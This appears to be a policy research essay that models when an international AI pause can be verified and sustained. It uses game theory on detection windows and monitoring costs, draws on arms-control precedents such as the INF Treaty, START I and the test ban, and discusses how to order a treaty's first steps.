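Gan gives each state a payoff for every outcome to find out whether both would still keep the agreement as the window shrinks. Avoiding catastrophe is worth 1 to a government, and sole control over what advanced AI makes possible is worth another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, each gets half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

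| Outcome for one state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other side doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused. Of the 1.5 each loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

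A state that discovers a violation in time can restart its own programme, which returns both sides to the race and gives it a payoff of 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6. It does better by restarting, so a potential cheater should believe its threat to do so.

### The least monitoring that deters and the most that states will pay

A cheater gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't find out in time and 1.0 if it does. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, against 2.5 for complying. Cheating is no longer better than complying once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

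Gan measures monitoring by how often it would expose a violation in progress. If inspectors expose a violation at random times, at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). That chance reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters cheating is 0.383/*w* findings a month. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, the states need only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average violation would take 31 months to come to light.

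Each state also has to be willing to accept the monitoring, which Gan assumes lowers its payoff by 27 units for every unit of *m*. Neither will give up more than the 1.5 units it gains from cooperating, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. The required monitoring reaches that limit when the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months (using unrounded figures).

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
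|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but each state would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the inspections. So the agreement ends, perhaps without anyone having cheated.

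Cooperation could end sooner than Gan calculates. Gan solves the game separately at each review date and keeps the payoffs fixed, so cooperation is worth 2.5 at month 12 even though the same calculation has it ending seven months later. Governments that foresaw the end would probably value the agreement less at month 12, and would have a reason to prepare for the race. Agreements with a fixed end date have the same problem, as discussed in the previous section.

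### Why a 68% chance of success doesn't tempt a cheater

If the chance of detection is only 32%, an attempted breakout succeeds 68% of the time. With Gan's payoffs, cheating is still worse on average than complying, because success leaves the cheater 0.7 better off than complying and discovery leaves it 1.5 worse off. With the payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 from the opening table of the payoff section, complying would stop being the better choice once the chance of success reached 50%, the same limit as for very patient governments in the breakout model.

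This much monitoring deters cheating but gives little protection if a government cheats anyway. A government might do so because it overestimates its ability to hide or values control more than the other side supposed, and it would then succeed about two times in three. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each state 5.2, while cooperation gains each only 1.5. Even if each spent the whole 1.5 on inspections, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. To stop breakouts as well as discourage them, the treaty would need monitoring that costs less than a third of what Gan assumes.

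### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the last date at which the states would still cooperate after changing one input at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart its research | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months | 10.9 |
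| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development would take 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring has one of the largest effects. If it doubles, the states need a response window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day. If it halves, they can cooperate until month 31.8. Gan's game no longer applies after that, because the example's pause ends at month 36 and the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up.

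A slow restart also shortens the time an agreement can hold, because the leader has to use part of the window to get its research going again. A state that dismissed its researchers or let its training systems decay during the pause would be easier to overtake. But preparations for a quick restart would also help a state break out of the agreement, so the other side may not accept them.

#### Matched safety research

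In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and has inspectors verify it. In simulations of a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. The game starts from an assumed 10% risk, so Gan applies the same proportional cut and gets 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting, the states will pay for more monitoring, and they need a window of only 5.44 months. The agreement then holds until month 25.5. Each percentage point of risk removed adds about two months.

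Checking the research may be harder than this suggests. The AI Futures Project expects that regulators will find it very difficult to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, since most projects will contain some of both. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, which would leave them little reason to disguise capability work as safety research. But any capability progress that got through would then be public, and the follower could use it in a breakout. Gan holds the follower's catch-up time fixed when adding the safety commitment, so the 25.5 months don't account for this help to the follower.

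### A more equal rival

In the main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, and diffusion supplies most of the rest of its progress. Gan then gives the follower more research capacity and less diffusion, while keeping it six months behind and equally fast at the start. The agreement lasts 8 months when diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, and 2.5 months when it supplies 41%. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months, which is less than the minimum of 6.89 months the states need, so the agreement could never start.

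China's share may well be higher than 1.7%. In Plan A, the United States holds 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China holds 8%, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organisation that broadly supports the plan. If China used its compute as productively as the United States, which has ten times as much, the square-root rule would put China's own research at about 32% of the American pace. That falls between Gan's cases of 27% and 42%, so the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone, about 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028, is nearer to Gan's assumption.

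If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two states could start an agreement if monitoring cost half as much, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months. At the original cost, the leader would have to be at least 11.6 months ahead for an agreement to start.

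When the two states are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If being ahead is all that counts, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would leave the other side unable to recover. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement can't start. If the cheater needs twelve months, the agreement lasts 12.4 months, and if the cheater needs the full eighteen, it lasts 22.8 months.

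An agreement lasts longer when the states are evenly matched. The main example gives each state an equal chance of gaining control in a race. If the leader's chance is 55%, the agreement lasts only 10.8 months, and at 60% it lasts 2.9 months. The agreement divides control in the same proportions as the race would, so the follower gains less from it and has more reason to cheat. Aarne and Petrie came close to the opposite conclusion, that the leader is the reluctant party, because their agreement is worth the same to both sides however badly one of them would do in a race. A drafter can change the division by promising the follower a larger share of the benefits than it could win by racing.

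### How far to trust the result

#### The payoffs

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the other payoff inputs are also illustrative. Small changes to these inputs greatly change how long the agreement lasts. If sole control is worth 3 instead of 4, the critical window is 4.6 months and the agreement lasts about 30 months. If both governments think a race carries a 30% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%, the critical window is 10.3 months and the agreement ends before month six. Experts disagree about AI risk by much more than ten percentage points.

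The risks in the game are also milder than those in the scenario that the rest of the model is based on, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed the risk was that high, the leader's threat to restart would not be credible. Its half of control is worth 2, but with a 20% chance of surviving the race, restarting would recover 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 it would spend on development. The leader would keep waiting, and the follower could cheat without fear of a response.

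Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to respond to cheating by racing becomes believable after 6.1 months. The states can sustain the agreement from then until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, discovered cheating always starts a race, so extreme danger removes the temptation to defect. In Gan's model, the other side decides whether to race, and a sufficiently frightened government won't.

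When Gan instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the threat is believable from the first day, but the states gain too little from cooperating to cover the cost of inspections. The agreement lasts about three days, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

#### The cost of monitoring

In the main example, enough monitoring at the start of the pause costs 0.86, more than the 0.8 a state would spend on developing AI. That seems too high if money is the only cost. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of Plan A, estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If those figures are roughly right, the states in Gan's model could afford far more monitoring, and the agreement would last much longer.

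The comparison isn't quite fair, because that equipment would monitor declared data centres. According to the same account, about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. Finding a secret programme in the remainder would depend more on intelligence work, and spending twice as much on that may not double the chance of success. Gan also counts only the resources used for monitoring, so the calculation leaves out what a state might lose by letting a rival's inspectors see its military or industrial secrets.

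The model assumes that every finding is true and that both governments learn of it. But in its last years of monitoring New START, the United States could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit. If the leader restarted on such evidence, it could end an agreement that the follower was keeping, but waiting for better evidence would use up the window.

#### Whether being overtaken is decisive

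Gan treats the follower's breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. But in the model's own simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader and still loses the race. The leader reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace.

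The nineteen months therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It might be valuable if the follower could use it to launch a crippling cyberattack or force concessions before the leader recovered. If only reaching the final stage matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the main threat to the agreement is a breakout by the leader.

Gan says much less about that threat. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader, even though the leader's chips are multiplying too. When Gan lets that window shrink as compute grows, and treats 12 months of full-speed progress as decisive, the leader becomes harder to deter than the follower and the agreement ends at month 12.4. If the leader needs all 18 months of progress for a decisive advantage, the agreement still ends at month 18.9. For an American or Chinese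 drafter, the choice between these two assumptions may matter more than anything in the follower's half of the model, because the United States has both the lead and most of the compute.

#### Other ways the agreement could fail

Even when every condition holds, racing is also a stable outcome, because each state will race if it expects the other to cheat, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Gan's calculation can show that an agreement is possible in a given month, but not that two governments would reach one or keep it.

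Several simplifications make the dates too late. Gan ignores discounting and any catastrophe before the end of the period, both of which would reduce what a cheater loses if the other side discovers the cheating late. Gan also assumes that whichever state finishes first ends the danger from the other's programme. On that assumption, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other programme carries on, the same pause cuts it only from 99% to 79%, so both governments would have less reason to pay for inspections.

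Repeated dealings could instead make the dates later. The states in Gan's model make one decision at each review and don't consider future agreements, but the earlier repeated game showed how the prospect of future cooperation can deter a patient government from defecting.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

The exact date changes across these tests, but in every variation that starts with a window, the states have less time to respond after two years than on the first day. Gan proves that the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero if its research capacity keeps growing while both frontiers are frozen. A treaty that lets chip stocks grow therefore needs a detection deadline that gets shorter at each review.

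How much shorter depends on how fast compute grows, and Gan's assumption that it doubles every six months is high for a pause in the late 2030s. In a supplement to Plan A, quoted by Forethought, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 but only 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034 to 2040. With the same payoffs and starting window, refitting Gan's equations to a doubling every year moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 35, and a doubling every eighteen months, near the middle of Plan A's range, moves it to about month 50. Both dates fall short of five years, though cheaper monitoring could make a five-year pause possible.

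Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about Plan A without Gan's model. It calls the accumulated compute "dry tinder", because a state that broke the agreement could use all of it at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make AI-driven research about five times as fast, compared with about three times under Gan's square-root rule. Forethought estimates that the roughly ten-thousandfold growth in compute under Plan A by 2040 would let a violator complete a year's worth of runaway progress in about a day. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could make the collapse of an agreement more dangerous.

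Banned algorithms could also shrink a real response window, even if nobody installed another chip. Under Plan A, companies publish the new methods they discover, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could start using the banned methods immediately, a possibility that Gan's model doesn't include.

Forethought would start by halting construction of new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If compute stopped growing in Gan's model while both frontiers stayed frozen, the window would remain at 12 months and the agreement would have no closing date. Allowing slow software progress loses part of that benefit, because new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. It may also produce systems whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer,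 but prefers to begin with a hardware limit because governments could relax it later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

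## Ordering the first steps of an agreement

Forethought advises beginning with a limit on hardware, but the drafter still has to decide what must happen before that limit applies. If it waits until every important state has joined and inspectors have counted the chips, both sides can race in the meantime. If it applies at once, nobody can verify compliance during the months when cheating is safest.

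### Which states must join first

A treaty enters into force, and so begins to bind its parties, once enough states have ratified it to satisfy its terms. The text can name the states that must ratify. Each named state then knows that it won't be bound before the others are, but any of them can block the treaty by not ratifying.

A veto of this kind has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force since its adoption in 1996. Xanthe Hall explains in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) that the treaty enters into force 180 days after every state on a list has ratified it. The list contains the 44 states that had nuclear research or power reactors at the time of the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but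 nine of the 44 had not, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

Some of the holdouts are waiting for one another. An article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, suggests that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

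States have mostly stopped testing nuclear weapons even though the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades, largely because the main nuclear powers observed voluntary moratoria. The delay has done more harm to verification. A provisional secretariat already runs a monitoring network, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. This meant that no state could demand one when Trump accused Russia and China in late 2025 of secret tests, which both deny. Such a gap would weaken an AI agreement more, because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but nothing comparable can detect a training run.

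Each state added to the list of those that must ratify makes failure more likely. If each state were 98% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 90% for a list of five and 41% for a list of 44.

A treaty could take effect once states holding a set share of the world's compute ratify it, instead of requiring particular states to ratify. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases used a similar rule, based on shares of emissions, and took effect in 2005 without the United States. China holds only 8% of the world's compute in Plan A, so an AI treaty could take effect without China even if the required share were 90%. Naming the United States and China and letting other states join later would be simpler. If more states have to be named, the treaty could let those that have ratified waive the requirement for the rest after two years.

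### Applying parts of the treaty early

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years. Applying an AI agreement provisionally would let inspectors start work while legislatures were still debating ratification.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, a state can end its provisional application of a treaty simply by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join. Provisional application therefore suits declarations and inspections better than limits, because the other side keeps what it has learned even if the arrangement collapses. Domestic law may also be an obstacle. American companies own most of the country's AI chips, and a president might lack the power to admit Chinese inspectors to private data centres before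 Congress has acted.

The United States and the Soviet Union started early in another way with START I, by making a separate agreement to show each other their missiles and bombers within 240 days of signature, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. START I itself took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union dissolved in the meantime.

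### Choosing the baseline date

The test-ban talks offer a precedent for the rush to build up before an expected freeze. Hall recounts that China and France announced during the talks that they needed more tests before stopping.

Setting the baseline at a past date removes much of the reward for building up before limits take effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, measured each country's cuts against its 1986 level. Formal talks opened only in December 1986, so a country gained almost nothing by raising production during them. To accommodate the Soviet Union, the protocol made an exception for factories already under construction. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide whether to make a similar exception for chips that companies have ordered but not received.

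An AI agreement should set its baseline for counting chips at a date before the talks are announced. If governments expected their chips to be counted as of the opening day, they would buy more in the weeks before it. The two governments could privately agree on a date some months earlier and publish it when the talks begin.

This approach becomes expensive if the talks drag on. In the earlier example, a state that kept buying chips through eighteen months of talks would end up 1.8 million over its limit. Its companies, having paid for those chips, would lobby for a later baseline. The treaty could let the companies run existing AI models on the surplus chips in inspected data centres. That would preserve much of the chips' commercial value, but the state could still use the chips in a breakout.

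An early date also requires proof of what each state owned then. Inspectors can't count the chips a state held in the past, so they would have to rely on sales records, customs data and old satellite photographs. The follower may object, since an early freeze preserves the leader's advantage. A single ceiling for both states would give neither a reason to hoard, though the leader might have to give up chips to get below it.

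### Declarations and inspections before limits

Arms-control treaties usually begin with each side declaring what it has. Inspectors then check the figures at the declared sites, in what negotiators call baseline inspections. The first two treaties to do this for American and Soviet nuclear missiles moved at very different speeds.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| From signature to entry into force | 6 months | 40 months |
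| Start of baseline inspections | 30 days later | 86 days later |
| Sites for inspection | 130 Soviet, 31 American | 71 in former Soviet states, 38 American |
| From signature to the end of the baseline | About 9 months | Nearly 4 years |

The START I site counts come from a US government news report by Carey (1995).

The INF Treaty was implemented quickly because both governments prepared before it took effect. Five weeks after signing it in December 1987, Ronald Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. The agency trained 20 teams, and both countries rehearsed with mock inspections. They exchanged corrected data eleven days before the treaty entered into force.

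The Soviet Union declared 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items, and the United States declared 2,332, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the two sides had declared. The lack of a baseline inspection at the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and the early destruction of some missiles may explain the gap.

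The inspectors also had to agree on what they were counting. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one team from each side measured a randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of equipment of each type, and all later inspectors used those measurements. Before inspectors count AI chips, the parties will need a similar standard for comparing an Nvidia chip with a slower Huawei one.

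A baseline inspection can confirm a declaration, but it may miss what a state leaves out. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that its army had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them without telling the American negotiators. An AI treaty should therefore require states to declare chips they have placed with allies or rent abroad, and give inspectors a right to visit undeclared sites. START I allowed inspections of suspect sites only at places on an agreed list, and only from the 165th day.

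Waiting for a complete baseline before applying any limits to AI would be risky. Even a nine-month baseline, as under the INF Treaty, would take half the time the leader in Gan's model needs to finish the race at full speed. The INF parties began destroying missiles while the baseline inspections were still going on. An AI agreement could likewise apply its most visible limits at once and add the others as inspectors finish their work.

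### Relying on intelligence while inspectors prepare

The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons long before they let inspectors in. Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that by 1963 they had spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests and still disagreed about on-site inspections. They settled for a ban on all but underground tests, because each side could detect the rest from outside the other's territory. Satellites made the SALT I limits on missiles possible in 1972.

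Even after inspections began, intelligence supplied most of the evidence on compliance, which inspectors then helped to confirm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and the same test applies to an AI agreement.

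*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to verify an AI agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into chips. This suggests starting with limits on new chip factories and large data centres, whose building sites and power lines are hard to hide. A cap on training runs would have to wait for inspectors. In the meantime, each side could promise not to disguise its data centres or interfere with the other's satellites.

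Relying on intelligence for long would cause problems because one side can detect violations better than the other, and a government that finds a violation may withhold its evidence to protect its sources. A temporary arrangement can also last a long time. The INF Treaty, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as the first American-Soviet arms-control treaty to include intrusive inspections, came 15 years after SALT I. The interim limits in an AI agreement should therefore expire on a fixed date unless inspections have begun.

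### Small reciprocal steps

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who distrust each other should divide a large exchange into small ones, so that neither risks much at a time. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government start by announcing a small concession, carrying it out without waiting for a deal, and inviting the other side to respond in kind. If the other side does, the next concession can be larger.

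The political scientist Andrew Kydd later studied which concessions build trust. A concession is evidence that a state intends to comply if a state that planned to cheat would lose too much by making it. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, he gave up troops that an invasion of Western Europe would have needed. Agreeing to the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents is much weaker evidence, because a government that meant to race could agree to it too.

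Suppose two states each promise to move 400,000 AI chips to a neutral country, where both can watch them. If they move all the chips at once, a state that secretly or openly keeps its share gains 12 but loses the benefits of continued cooperation, which are worth 5, so it does better by cheating. If they move 100,000 at a time, a state that withholds one batch gains only 3 and still loses 5, so it does better by sending the batch.

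This works only if someone counts each batch before the next one leaves. Otherwise, a state could withhold two batches before the other noticed and gain 6. After the final batch, each state must also still have cooperation worth 5 to lose, such as continuing trade. If the only benefit were the remaining exchanges, each state would withhold the last batch and, expecting the other to do the same, could withhold earlier ones too. The batches may also differ in importance. If the last 100,000 chips would make a forbidden training run possible, a state could gain more than 5 by withholding them.

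Dividing a pause into stages doesn't solve the problem in the same way. The two states could stop their largest training runs in January and smaller ones in April, July and October. Each stage might look safe when it began, but once all four were in force, a state could restart all its training runs while the other was still pausing. It would gain the full 12 and lose only 5, however faithfully it had complied until then.

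Small steps work best for separate acts that a state can't easily reverse. A government can't take back a declaration once the other side has read it, and it would struggle to recover chips it had sent to a neutral country. Chips kept under seal at home give the other side less security, because the government could break all the seals in one night.

Moving chips first can still make a later pause more stable. If a state's gain from breaking the pause fell from 12 to 4 as a result, the state would have more to lose than to gain by breaking it. But if each batch took three months to move and count, the pause would start a year later.

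### Why lasting agreements take longer to negotiate

Before two states can enforce an agreement, they have to settle its terms. In Fearon's model, they bargain over two possible deals. Both would take either deal over none, but they disagree about which is better, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way. Once they agree on a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma like the one earlier.

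If they don't settle at once, the expected delay in years is:

*d* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*)]

Here *d* is the difference in value between the two deals, *r* is the annual rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement. In Fearon's example, *d* is 1 and each cost is 5.

| Annual discount rate | Expected delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
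|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

Fearon gives the 63% figure, and the other rows use the same formula. The figures describe the slowest outcome possible in the model, so the states may settle sooner.

Patient states hold out longer in negotiations because they expect to live with the terms for longer and because delay matters less to them. Their patience also makes an agreement easier to enforce. Halving the discount rate from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the tolerable detection delay in the earlier repeated game, but it also doubles the expected length of the talks in Fearon's model.

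Fearon finds the same pattern when an agreement has an end date, since states have less reason to fight over terms that will soon lapse. Tingley describes a related effect in the shifts of power discussed earlier, where a declining state that cares more about the future has more reason to fight now.

Some history fits the model. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority expired. Fearon also cites a 1955 memo in which the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely. Dulles treated this as bargaining power that the United States should not give up for little in return. An American official who expects China to remain short of chips might reason the same way, while a Chinese official who expects the shortage to end would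 also see a reason to wait.

The result depends on how the states bargain. If they can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, models of this kind usually predict immediate agreement. Fearon also warns that governments may not bargain seriously over agreements they think they can't enforce. A long argument over the number of inspections may therefore be a better sign than quick agreement on a vague statement.

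Fear of AI should shorten the talks by raising the cost of having no agreement. If that yearly cost doubles to 10 for each state, the expected delay in the 10% case falls from a year to six months. Narrowing the dispute shortens the talks more. If the difference between the two deals instead falls from 1 to 0.2, the expected delay is about ten weeks.

A short first agreement would probably be quicker to sign but harder to enforce. In the earlier table of end dates, a two-year agreement fails even if detection takes only one year. A short agreement would therefore need limits that each side can check quickly, such as a halt to data centre construction. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach to offensive missiles in 1972, with a five-year interim agreement whose limits they could monitor by satellite.

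### Agreeing now on a pause later

Governments that disagree about whether AI is already dangerous might still agree on what to do if it becomes so. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would set a compute threshold above which every model needs an audit. Government AI safety institutes would test these models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development stopped.

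A sceptical government could easily agree to pause if the institutes found such a risk, because it would expect them never to find one. The two sides might also bargain less hard over a pause that may never happen. Meanwhile, they could build up the audits and inspections that the pause would need.

If the institutes do find a danger, the government that has to stop would be under the greatest temptation to defect, because a model that could escape human control may also be close to giving its owner a decisive advantage. The treaty recommendations require governments to pause the dangerous model, which would probably belong to the leader, so the follower could keep working until its own models became dangerous. In its summary, the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, refers more broadly to pausing AI. A treaty would have to specify that both states stop at the same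 capability level.

#### Who decides that a pause is necessary

Under the proposal, the institutes judge the risk and governments enforce the pause, but the institutes are also government bodies. For security reasons, each institute might be able to examine only its own country's models, in which case the United States would have to accept China's assessment of Chinese models. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

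The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose each institute correctly identifies a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly judges a safe one dangerous 10% of the time, and that their judgements are independent.

| Institutes that must find unacceptable risk | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 91% | 19% |
| Both of two | 49% | 1% |
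| At least two of three | 78% | 3% |

If either institute could order a pause, China could halt a safe American model to gain time to catch up, but if both had to agree, the United States could block a pause on a dangerous model of its own. Adding a third institute, from a country that both governments trust, looks better on these numbers. It would help less if all three institutes used the same flawed tests. The Trump administration has also been hostile to international bodies with the power to order this kind of pause.

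The tests are also immature. Britain's own institute has said that the tests can't certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Governments could agree in advance which result would require a pause. It would be much harder to design a safe trial of whether an AI system would escape human control.

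An agreement needs a rule for inconclusive tests. The proposal requires developers to convince the institutes that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but it orders a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. A developer could therefore fail to convince the institutes without triggering a pause. For the largest models, it would be safer to pause until the developer has convinced them, although a sceptical government would then be giving up much more by signing.

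A conditional pause therefore seems more useful alongside early hardware limits than in place of them. The audits and reporting rules can start immediately, but if chip stocks keep growing while governments wait for evidence, governments may have very little time to respond by the time the pause begins.

### Conditions for each limit and signs of failure

| Step | What should be in place first |
|---|---|
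| Opening of talks | A baseline date earlier than the announcement, and a promise not to conceal data centres |
| Halt to new data centres and chip factories | Agreed definitions of both, evidence that each side can detect construction, and an expiry date in case inspections don't begin |
| Declarations of chips and sites | A common unit of compute, rules for chips abroad, and a short period for correcting mistakes without penalty |
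| Movement of each batch of chips | A confirmed count of the previous batch, and a host that both sides trust |
| Cap on training runs | Baseline inspections of declared sites, access to undeclared ones, and an expected detection delay shorter than the response window |
| General pause | Enough chips out of national control that restarting no longer pays, and a rule for who can order and end the pause |

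The first warning of defection may be that a state prepares too little for inspections. The United States created its inspection agency within weeks of signing the INF Treaty. A government that hasn't named its inspectors six months after signing an AI agreement probably doesn't expect to use them. Unexplained chip orders after the baseline date are another bad sign, as are declarations that a government corrects only when confronted with intelligence.

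Later, a state may delay inspections of the same few sites, send smaller batches of chips than it promised, or ask to renew the interim limits without admitting inspectors. Each of these may have an innocent explanation. START I's baseline inspections began about six weeks after the earliest date in the treaty, but the United States carried out 335 inspections in the first seven years and Russia 243, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. Delays that repeatedly keep inspectors out of the same data centre are harder to excuse. The treaty should let the other side withhold its next batch of chips after a missed inspection deadline, while keeping the existing limits in force.

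## Choosing benefits and penalties that keep states in

A threat to withhold the next batch of chips works only while the other state wants them. Withholding any other benefit works the same way, so a benefit's timing and source matter as much as its size.

### Why a one-off payment fails

Suppose a follower has the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual compliance, 5 for cheating alone and 1 for racing) and a discount factor of 0.9. The leader offers it a payment of 10 to sign. Once the follower has been paid, it faces the same choice as before, so it will comply only if it would have complied without the payment.

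The leader could instead pay 1 per period, which has the same present value of 10, and stop if it discovers a violation. The follower then gets 4 per period for complying, 6 while it cheats undetected and 1 once a race begins. It will now comply if detection takes up to eight periods, compared with six before.

The payment also shifts some of the temptation to cheat from the follower to the leader. While it is paying, the leader gets 2 for complying and 4 for cheating undetected, and it would cheat if the follower needed more than three periods to detect it. That may be acceptable if the leader's violations would be detected quickly, as American ones probably would. But the best benefits are worth more to the receiver than what the giver gives up to provide them.

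A treaty on fur seals worked this way. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the climate experiments, describes it in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of a 1995 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The seals bred on American and Russian land, but Canadian and Japanese ships hunted them so wastefully at sea that they nearly died out. In 1911 the four sides banned hunting at sea, and the United States and Russia agreed to give Canada and Japan part of each year's harvest. The 1957 version set the share at 15%. If the parties couldn't settle a violation, any of them could give notice and end the whole treaty nine months later. Canada and Japan could have gone back to hunting at sea if the skins had stopped arriving, so the United States and Russia had a reason to keep sending them.

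### Sharing technology with a follower that stops racing

Knowledge is convenient to give because the giver keeps it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the follower gives up the dangerous line of research and the leader shares other advances. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps states with civilian nuclear technology.

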